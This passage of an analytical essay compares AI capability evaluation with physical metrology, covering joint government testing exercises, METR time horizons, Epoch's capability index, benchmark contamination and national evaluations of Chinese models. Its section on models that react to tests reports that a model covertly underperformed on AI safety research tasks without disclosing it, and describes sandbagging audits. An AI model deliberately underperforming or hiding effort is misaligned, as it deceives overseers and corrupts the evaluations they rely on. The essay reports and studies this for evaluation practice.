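| Benchmark | Cybench or Intercode | The largest effect: roughly 10% or less on Cybench, well over half on Intercode |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 0.55 to 1.15 | Higher values hurt Model E but had little effect on Model F |
| Token limit | 2.5 or 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Prompt | Two alternatives to the standard prompt | No significant effect |
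| Tools | Without bash or without Python | No significant effect |

To separate these effects, the British institute used a hierarchical statistical model. Such a model gives every task its own difficulty but assumes that tasks from the same benchmark have something in common. The chance *p* of solving a task depends on a sum of terms, in simplified form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{task} + \text{AI model} + \text{settings} + (\text{AI model} \times \text{temperature})$$

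The last term lets temperature affect one AI model more than the other. The analysis also allows the number of successes in ten attempts to vary more than it would if *p* were constant. It produces a 95% range for each effect, which helps analysts distinguish effects from random variation.

Temperature did stand out. On Intercode, Model E's average score was about 39% lower at the highest setting than at the lowest. It tried more than twice as many different steps, but most of the additional ones did not help. Model F was less sensitive, possibly because its other settings excluded very unlikely words. The report's key findings and *International joint testing exercise*, the summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, both name the wrong model as the more sensitive one, so an evaluator who relied on either would adjust that model's temperature instead of Model E's.

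Doubling Model E's token budget for Cybench hardly helped, even though the model had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. This was because it often repeated a plan that had already failed, which evaluators could learn from the records but not from the scores alone. A better model might have benefited from the additional tokens.

The findings of "no significant effect" need some caution. The institutes tried only two other prompts, and one of them lowered Model F's average on Intercode from 56.5% to 50.8%. That drop is nearly as large as the gap that worried the institutes in the pilot, but here it was within the noise. Removing the tools was also a mild change, because bash and Python stayed installed and the agents could often reach one through the other. On Intercode, removing the Python tool hardly changed the score, but the agents used many times more tokens.

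Some failures were the institutes' fault. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required the agent to download a file that was unreachable from the test environment, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Some of these tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the scores probably underestimated both models, and the environment may partly explain Model E's lead over Model F.

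The cybersecurity tests came close to a comparison between laboratories, since three institutes ran the same baseline. However, the report analyses the results by model and setting, not by institute, so it shows the effect of changing the temperature but not whether Britain, Australia and the AI Office got the same score on the baseline.

### The guide of July 2026

The Network seems not to have published another joint test since then. It has instead been turning the lessons into written advice. In February 2026 members announced that they agreed on some points, such as including uncertainty estimates and describing methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They did not agree on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). Metrologists who compare kilograms have a standard template, which makes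 it easier to see what a laboratory has left out.

The Network completed its first guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). Some of the advice would have helped in the earlier exercises. The Network tells evaluators to state an uncertainty with every result and attempt each task several times. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This comparison would probably have caught Singapore's fault sooner, but evaluators who make it lose the protection against bias that NIST's physicists had when they measured the Planck constant blind.

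The guide lets evaluators choose the prompt, the number of attempts and how to combine them, but requires them to record and justify these choices. All three SQuAD 2.0 prompts from the pilot could satisfy it, although their scores differed by more than nine points. A foreign institute that followed the guide could explain such a gap more easily because the records would show the prompts, but the guide would not have prevented it. The Network also leaves open whether a cheaper, shortened test counts as good practice and what an evaluator with little money should do first.

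The guide covers existing automated tests of a model's abilities. It excludes agents, tests of safeguards, assessments by experts in a field and tests of what a model tends to do. It also excludes uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with an alternative such as an internet search. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. The Network's exercises in 2025 dealt mainly with safeguards and agents, so its own guide does not cover most of what it tested that year. The guide also does not cover many of the most worrying abilities, such as attacking a computer network over many steps or helping a novice make a weapon.

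Members have begun to fill some of these gaps. Singapore's institute has written a paper on testing whole AI systems, and Canada's has written one that argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous material such as test questions about biological weapons. The Network plans to work on agents next.

Much of the guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a voluntary draft, open for comments until 31 March 2026, and the Network was still citing the draft in July. NIST AI 800-2 also covers how to analyse and report results, and it applies to agents as well as models. Princeton researchers commented that an accurate model can still be unreliable and asked NIST to make reliability a separate goal of evaluation.

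Adopting one member's draft saved the other members work, much as basing the new metre on France's old one saved the delegates of the 1870s from measuring the Earth again. But those delegates then put the new metre under international control. A Chinese institute that wanted to follow the Network's guide would be relying on a document that an American agency wrote and can revise.

### How close the exercises came to a key comparison

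The pilot had several features of a key comparison. Three laboratories measured the same object, published their results under their own names and described their methods. An open-weight model has an advantage over a gauge block as a travelling standard, because every laboratory can have an identical copy at the same time, though hosting arrangements may still differ.

The later exercises were larger but less suitable for comparing laboratories. The published results also do not identify which model received which score, so an outside laboratory could download Mistral Large and Gemma 2 and run the multilingual prompts on them, but it would not know which published scores to compare with its own.

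None of the exercises had a reference value. For GSM8K, the weighted mean of the British and American scores would have given a reference value of 95.7%. The American score was 0.7 points above that, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.6, and the British score was 0.9 points below it, with an uncertainty of 0.9. The same calculation for SQuAD 2.0 gives 79.3, which no institute obtained. That would be a poor estimate of the model's ability, because the Americans had already shown that it could do better with a good prompt. Metrologists can average their results because they expect errors to fall on both sides of the true value, but a poor prompt usually makes a model's score too low.

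The institutes also did not submit their results in secret. Each exercise used different models, tasks and groups of institutes, so nobody can tell whether an institute has become better at measuring. Germany's laboratory found the error in its silicon spheres after its results had been too low in two rounds. In the AI exercises, a similar error in one institute's software could go unnoticed if the next exercise used other software.

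NIST has started a separate programme that uses unpublished test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary and that the first phase, planned for summer 2026, would accept only a few outside models. The unpublished data resemble the hidden chemicals in the OPCW's tests, but NIST's programme tests models rather than the laboratories that evaluate them.

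Unlike laboratories under the 1999 arrangement, no institute in the Network has a published list of what it can measure and how accurately. An AI institute could, for example, claim to measure a model's success rate on Cybench to within five percentage points under a stated protocol. Without such claims, an institute has no recognition to lose, so a poor result in a joint exercise has no formal consequences. Singapore's first score led only to some debugging and a corrected table.

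## Why an AI capability is harder to measure than a mass

The Network's institutes could adopt sealed submissions and published lists of claims without any new science, but they would still have no unit like the kilogram for reporting their results. A model that scores 62% on one set of tasks would score lower on a harder set. Researchers have proposed two kinds of common scale. One grades tasks by how long people take to do them, and the other combines scores from many benchmarks.

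### Human working time as a scale

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model gets six attempts at every task, and analysts fit a curve to the results:

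$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* the human time in minutes. A more capable model has a larger *α*, and *β* describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. If *α* is 4.2 and *β* is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same curve gives 26 minutes if the model must succeed 80% of the time.

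The name misleads many readers. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

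Horizons have grown quickly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's at about 4 minutes. By March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the tasks and few long ones remained. In May METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), whose title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and says that horizons double every 3.6 months.

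The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. In the earlier set of 228 tasks, 29% of the times were an expert's estimate rather than a valid measurement. The problem was worse for long tasks, where METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured times for only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates several other effects, and ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) adds more from an independent reanalysis. Together, these results are a rough start on an uncertainty budget.

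| Source of doubt | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Enlarging the set from 170 to 228 tasks | GPT-5 up 55% |
| Correcting a mistake in how METR fitted the curve | Recent models down by up to 20% |
| Allowing for noise in the human times | Leading models down perhaps 30%, with 0 to 60% possible |
| Counting people's failed attempts | Up 28 to 47% |
| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 |

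A factor of 2.3 is slightly worse than the factor of two that American officials quoted for their estimates of Soviet nuclear tests. As with those tests, an error shared by all the estimates matters less for some questions than for others. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident about how fast models are improving on such tasks while being unsure whether a particular model has a horizon of 10 hours or 20.

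### An index built from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group, takes the other approach. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI), using a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. If several models have taken both a hard benchmark and an easy one, their scores show how much harder the first is, and a model that took only the hard one can then go on the same scale. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

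$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

Only differences between *C* and *D* matter in this formula, so someone has to choose the zero and the size of a point. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. On this scale, GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and an *a* of 0.1, the formula gives expected scores of about 65% for Astra and about 60% for Fable.

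The two-point lead is smaller than the effect of choosing different benchmarks. Astra's value is 170 using only mathematics benchmarks and 164 using only software benchmarks, where it is three points behind Fable. A single number for general capability doesn't show this difference, and a government worried about cyberattacks would care more about the software ranking. METR's horizons are also an input to the index (Epoch AI), so agreement between the two scales is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

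### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that none of these scales can show how much better one model is than another. Benchmark results may be good only for ranking, since nobody knows whether going from 40% to 60% is a small or a large improvement. The index's intervals depend on the statistical model behind it.

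Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise in a straight line with length for longer tasks either.

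Temperature had this problem for more than a century. Instrument makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on their thermometers and divided the space between into equal degrees. But mercury and alcohol expand unevenly, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agreed at both fixed points could disagree in between, and nobody could say which was right. The measurements were still useful. A doctor could recognise a fever, and two laboratories with mercury thermometers could compare results. Physicists were able to define temperature without relying on a particular liquid only after they had a theory of heat. AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability and may never get one.

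How much this matters depends on the decision. Someone forecasting when AI will automate research needs to know the size of the steps between scores. A treaty that capped scores on an agreed test would need only the order of the scores, since inspectors would check whether a model was above the cap.

### Hardness, a quantity defined by its test

Metrologists also work with quantities defined only by a test procedure. The best known is the hardness of steel, which has no SI unit. Factories still buy and sell steel by its hardness, and national laboratories hold key comparisons of it.

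In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a force of 98 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, and records the depth. It raises the force to 1,471 newtons, holds it for a few seconds, returns to the first force and records the depth again. If the cone is now *h* millimetres deeper than at first, the hardness is

$$\text{HRC} = 100 - \frac{h}{0.002}$$

A dent that deepens by 0.08 mm gives a hardness number of 60, typical of a good kitchen knife, and one that deepens by 0.14 mm gives 30. The number describes how one metal responded to a particular cone and particular forces, so the knife isn't twice as hard, in any deeper sense, as a metal that scores 30.

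Every part of a hardness test's procedure affects the result. Steel keeps yielding slowly under load, so a laboratory that holds the force longer gets a deeper dent and a lower hardness number. Early standards allowed a range of holding times, and competent laboratories that chose different times got different results. Metrologists responded by agreeing on narrower ranges for the times, the speed and the shape of the indenting cone. Each of these is an ordinary physical quantity with its own traceability, although hardness itself is traceable only to the procedure.

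Laboratories check their hardness-testing machines with steel blocks of certified hardness. If a machine reads 62 on a block certified at 60, the operator knows something is wrong before testing a customer's steel.

For AI, this suggests starting with one narrow scale instead of a unit of intelligence. Governments could agree on one strict evaluation protocol for cyberattack tasks and give it a name. They would publish reference scores for a few open-weight models, which would serve as the steel blocks. A laboratory would first run those models and compare its scores with the published ones. In the pilot, this check would have exposed Singapore's faulty arithmetic score without another institute's result. Because open models are weaker than the best closed ones, the check might miss errors that affect only very long answers or very hard tasks.

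The World Health Organization's International Units depend on a reference material instead of a procedure. When laboratories began measuring Covid antibodies in 2020, their tests used unrelated scales. The WHO distributed ampoules of freeze-dried plasma from recovered patients and declared that each contained 250 units of neutralising activity. A laboratory could then test this plasma beside its own samples and report how they compared. When the stock ran low in 2022, the WHO had to introduce a replacement, calibrated against the original.

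Epoch's two reference models serve a similar purpose, but private companies control both. Anthropic retired one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from its own service in October 2025, so outsiders cannot count on being able to run it on a new benchmark. An open-weight reference model would avoid this problem because outsiders could keep their own copies, and copying does not deplete the supply.

### Whether the score reflects the ability

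A reproducible procedure can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences. Many claimed to test abstract qualities such as reasoning or safety whose definitions researchers dispute. Some used whatever questions were easy to get. For example, a mathematics exam written for students without calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model's high score on it may not carry over to problems with less convenient ones. Only 16% of the articles presenting the benchmarks used statistical tests when comparing models.

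METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, unlike most office work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Its November update included tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own office, and that none met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index.

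Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios probably overstate the error in METR's measurements, since part of the difference may come from converting between scales. Even if the true gap were a tenth as large, it would be too large to treat a time horizon as a forecast of useful work.

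Engineers have the same difficulty with hardness, which they often use as a stand-in for resistance to wear. They deal with it by running drills and gears until the parts fail and checking how well hardness predicted the result. The relationship holds only for some steels, and engineers learn which ones from these tests. AI evaluators can run the same kind of check for office work, as Epoch did, and to some extent for hacking, since they can build realistic networks and attack them.

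Evaluators cannot check whether quiz scores predict the most dangerous uses of a model, because nobody will let a novice try to build a biological weapon with its help. The evidence will have to come from harmless tasks that experts consider similar, and experts from rival states may disagree about whether they are.

### The score depends on who is asking

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026 its organiser, ARC Prize, reported that the same trained model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup, higher than Astra's score on that setup. A fair ranking of their best performance would need a setup adapted to Claude as well.

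Forbidding a model to write out its reasoning has an even larger effect. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour when it answers directly. Faisal reports a time horizon of a working week for the same model. The two figures come from different tasks, so they are not strictly comparable, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

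Published results rarely contain enough detail to resolve this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) examined about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Measures reported more than once may be unrepresentative, because organisations might be more likely to publish a second result when the first looks doubtful.

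The length of a gauge block also depends on conditions, so the measurement protocol specifies a temperature of 20 °C. ARC Prize did much the same when it reported a standard score and an adapted one under separate labels. Two governments could agree on a standard setup for comparing their laboratories, then let each laboratory make its own best effort in a second round.

This makes standard scores comparable, but it doesn't settle the second number, which is the most a model could do in the hands of a determined attacker. Governments want to know that number for dangerous capabilities. Every result is only a lower bound on it, and a better method may raise that bound next month. Measuring a gauge block at 20 °C with more skill does not reveal extra length in the same way.

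### Tests that wear out

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all its games and that leading AI models scored under 1%. Later that year, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and reported that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark (*GPT-6 Astra*).

A perfect score puts a lower bound on a model's success rate, but it doesn't show how much harder a task would have to be before the model failed. If a model solves all of 40 tasks drawn at random from a larger pool, its true success rate on that pool is probably above 93%, since a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of solving them all. Statistical methods also work less well when scores are close to the maximum. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a study of direct answers,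 reports that the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which made the fitted curve less appropriate.

Instruments for testing hardness also have a limited range. The Rockwell C scale works from about 20 to 70, so laboratories test softer metals with a ball instead of a cone and with less force, and report the result on a different scale. They can relate the two scales by testing the same metals on both. Epoch's index connects old benchmarks to new ones in this way, but the link is weak if few models have scores on both. Anthropic has its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones for this reason.

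Tests also become less informative when models train on them. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), by Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, looked for signs of this in a popular benchmark of real programming faults by giving models only the description of a fault and asking which file contained it. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time for projects in the benchmark, and up to 53% for projects outside it. They had probably seen the benchmark's projects in training. They may have memorised the specific repairs or just become familiar with well-known programs, and either would make the benchmark score a poor guide to how they handle unfamiliar code.

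A certified steel block has a similar weakness. Each test leaves a dent that hardens the metal around it, so the operator has to move to a fresh spot and eventually buy a new block. AI evaluators can keep tasks private and write new ones, as the OPCW prepares fresh samples for every proficiency test. They then need to show that the new tasks are as hard as the old, which they can do by running several older models on both. The main obstacle is cost. To learn how hard a week-long task is, evaluators have to pay several experts for a week each, and the experts who fail provide only a hint of its difficulty.

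### Models that react to the test

A language model can behave differently depending on what it infers from its instructions about the purpose of a test, whereas a steel block yields by the same amount whatever the technician plans to do with the result.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports showing models both tests and records of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Models have improved since. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* described a study of 19 tests of models' conduct and 36 tests of their abilities, in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart.

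Recognising a test affects the result only if the model then works differently. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, also from November 2026, shows that a model's effort can depend on what it believes the work is for. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as research on AI safety and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16% in the capability tasks, without saying that it was holding back. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it.

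These were research tasks, not tests of dangerous abilities, so we can't assume the same six-point gap in a hacking evaluation. The mechanism is still worrying for evaluators because they routinely ask models to do things that would be wrong outside a test. If doubts of this kind lowered a model's score on a weapons question, the score would look the same as if the model didn't know the answer.

Evaluators can partly guard against this by repeating a test under several descriptions of its purpose and treating a large spread in results as a warning. OpenAI found the gap with an ordinary controlled experiment that changed the stated purpose and kept the work the same. This check would miss a model that held back equally under every description.

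Further training works better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. However, training a model on even a single correct demonstration of the task generally brought back the hidden ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can report the higher score either way. But training the model requires access to its weights or the developer's help.

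Volkswagen's defeat device is the obvious precedent, but engineers had to write it, and investigators could eventually make them explain it. OpenAI, by contrast, could not find the exact cause of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, even though it had trained the model and had full access to it.

### Which objections practice can answer

Better practice can address many of these problems. Governments can manage without a natural unit if they agree on a procedure and check their laboratories with reference models. They can document the setup, and replace tasks that are no longer useful while keeping a link to the old scale. This requires money and people to do it every few months, but no scientific discovery. The 1999 arrangement suggests that a handful of leading institutes would do most of the work.

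Evaluators can check the validity of a coding test against real work, but for a test of capabilities related to mass-casualty weapons they would have to rely partly on expert opinion.

Two of the difficulties have no real counterpart in the measurement of masses and lengths. Governments most want to know the most a model could do with any method, including methods nobody has invented yet, so an unchanged copy of a model may become more dangerous after its evaluation. The model may also perform differently depending on how it interprets the test. Both difficulties push scores below what the model could do. If an evaluator has ruled out cheating and used fresh tasks, a high score is good evidence that the model has the ability, whichever government reports it. A rival government would need far more information before it had reason to accept a low score, including the date of the evaluation,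 the methods tried and whether the evaluator could train the model.

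## Who evaluates AI models in the United States, China and Europe

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, three of China's leading AI developers, let anyone download their main models. The US government can therefore test these models without asking the companies or Beijing, and does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST, the US metrology institute, whose physicists compare kilogram standards with their Chinese counterparts at NIM. Chinese testers have less freedom because the strongest American models can't be downloaded.

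Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. The unit has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it published the evaluations described here as CAISI.

### American tests of Chinese models

The first of these evaluations, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists the DeepSeek models as R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. The American models did better on nearly every benchmark, and Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI published the results with a statement from Lutnick, who said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

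Later evaluations covered one new model at a time.

| Chinese model | Date of evaluation | CAISI's main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026, with Britain | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well below the best American models |
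| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | September 2026 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The evaluations also contain findings that favour the Chinese models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), publicly known tricks for hijacking an agent never worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI would probably have left these results out if it had wanted only to discredit Chinese AI.

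Z.ai and CAISI disagreed about GLM-5.2's programming ability. The company placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI placed it significantly below the older Opus 4.6, based on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language. The scores below, in percent with standard errors, show how much the choice of test mattered.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
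|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one, PortBench. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on material close to the public tasks. But the benchmarks also test different work, since the public one involves repairing a program and PortBench involves translating it. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the public test and lost to it on PortBench, and that alone doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the public test. Z.ai's engineers could find out what caused GLM-5.2's gap by studying PortBench, but then it would no longer be private.

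### What another laboratory could repeat

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 describes its tests in detail that would help an outside laboratory repeat them. The agency downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on rented servers. It used the version with rounded parameters that Z.ai seems to serve to customers, and the report names the processors, the agent software and the settings. CAISI also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that its installation worked. For mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

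The report also defines the computing budget precisely. In the hacking challenges of a benchmark called CTF-Archive, each attempt could use up to a million "weighted tokens". Each token the model writes counts in full, each token it reads counts 2%, and each new token it reads counts an additional 23%. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, one million of them new, has used 300,000 + 400,000 + 230,000, or 930,000 weighted tokens.

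A foreign laboratory could therefore repeat the public tests on the Chinese model fairly closely. It could not repeat PortBench or the safeguard tests, which use private questions. The American models would be even harder to retest, because CAISI measured versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 that the public can't get, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off.

The report doesn't explain how CAISI calculated its standard errors, but the figures give a clue. ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, has 41 tasks with 16 possible successes in each. If the agency made three attempts at every task and treated all 1,968 outcomes as independent, GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% would have a standard error of

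$$\sqrt{\frac{0.214 \times 0.786}{41 \times 16 \times 3}} \approx 0.9\%$$

which is the published figure, and the same formula reproduces the errors for the American models. The outcomes aren't independent, however, because a model that takes over a program usually collects many of the 16 successes at once. If CAISI did calculate the errors this way, they are probably too small.

### One benchmark, four testers

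ExploitBench comes closer than any other test to allowing a comparison between rival countries' evaluations, because Chinese, American, British and Japanese testers have all used it on the same Chinese models. Each task concerns a known flaw in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to write an attack. The benchmark's software then runs the attack and records the result, from a crash to full control over what the program does next.

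When Japan's AI Safety Institute first tested GLM-5.3 in the autumn of 2026, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, less than a quarter of the older GLM-5.2's score. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, the institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted an attack for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that govern how the test software handles the model's reasoning, including whether the model sees its earlier reasoning at the next step. After the changes, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34, and every task received a grade. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it doesn't know how much each contributed.

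A government that published the first result would have told its banks and power companies that the new model was nearly harmless. The Japanese testers had reason to doubt that result because others had already reported that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. They would have had no such reports about an unreleased model.

The table converts all the published scores to percentages.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | How it counted attempts on GLM-5.3 |
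|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4 | 54.4 | Pooled the successes from three "revisions", apparently repeated runs |
| CAISI | 21.4 | about 61 | Took the best of three attempts |
| UK AISI / CAISI | 24 | – | – |
| Japan, first settings | 17.5 | 3.8 | One attempt |
| Japan, corrected settings | 21.0 | 52.1 | One attempt |

Apart from Japan's first attempt, the scores for GLM-5.2 differ by at most 3.4 points, although nobody had organised a comparison. By contrast, the Network's three institutes differed by more than nine points on SQuAD 2.0. Z.ai had a commercial reason to report a high score, and the American agency had a political reason to stress either the model's weakness or its danger. Neither motive seems to have affected the scores much, probably because anyone could download the model and check.

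The scores for GLM-5.3 are harder to compare because the testers counted successes differently. If a model succeeds at steps A and B in one run and at A and C in another, its best single run has two successes, but pooling the runs gives three. Z.ai pools the runs, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. That is the most generous of the testers' rules, yet CAISI's score was about 7 points higher. The most likely explanation is that the model performed better with CAISI's test software than with Z.ai's.

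Japan scored the closed model Opus 4.8 at 32.6% and CAISI scored it at 38.1%, a gap of 5.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for GLM-5.2. CAISI had access to a version with fewer safeguards, and Japan apparently did not rerun Opus 4.8 with the corrected settings, so there is no way to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Even an agreed score would be weak evidence of how well a model could attack real companies. The Japanese institute warns that GLM-5.3 may have seen these flaws and their solutions in training. A model that can control V8 in a test environment may also still be unable to escape the browser's other defences.

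### Chinese tests and standards

China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions formed in February 2025, officially represents the country at international meetings. The association links existing universities and laboratories, and its members do much of the testing in their own programmes.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the broadest work on severe risks. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, issued a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. A companion report gives results from tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It places the models in green, yellow and red zones, where red means the developer should suspend development or release.

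No model was in a red zone. None had reached the yellow zone for hacking, but the laboratory could not rule out that most belonged in it for biological and chemical risks. A follow-up in February 2026 used harder hacking scenarios. The laboratory also helped develop PACEBench, whose tasks imitate attacks on real servers, some of them behind defences. None of the models tested in 2025 got past the defences. Those results came before Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so they are weak evidence about today's models.

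Concordia AI monitors more models, using existing benchmarks. Its first report, in November 2025, covered 50 models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe. For each of four areas, the report combined a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards into one risk score, so a model could score as less risky because it was weaker or because it refused more often. A government that wants to know what an open-weight model can do would need separate scores for abilities and safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals.

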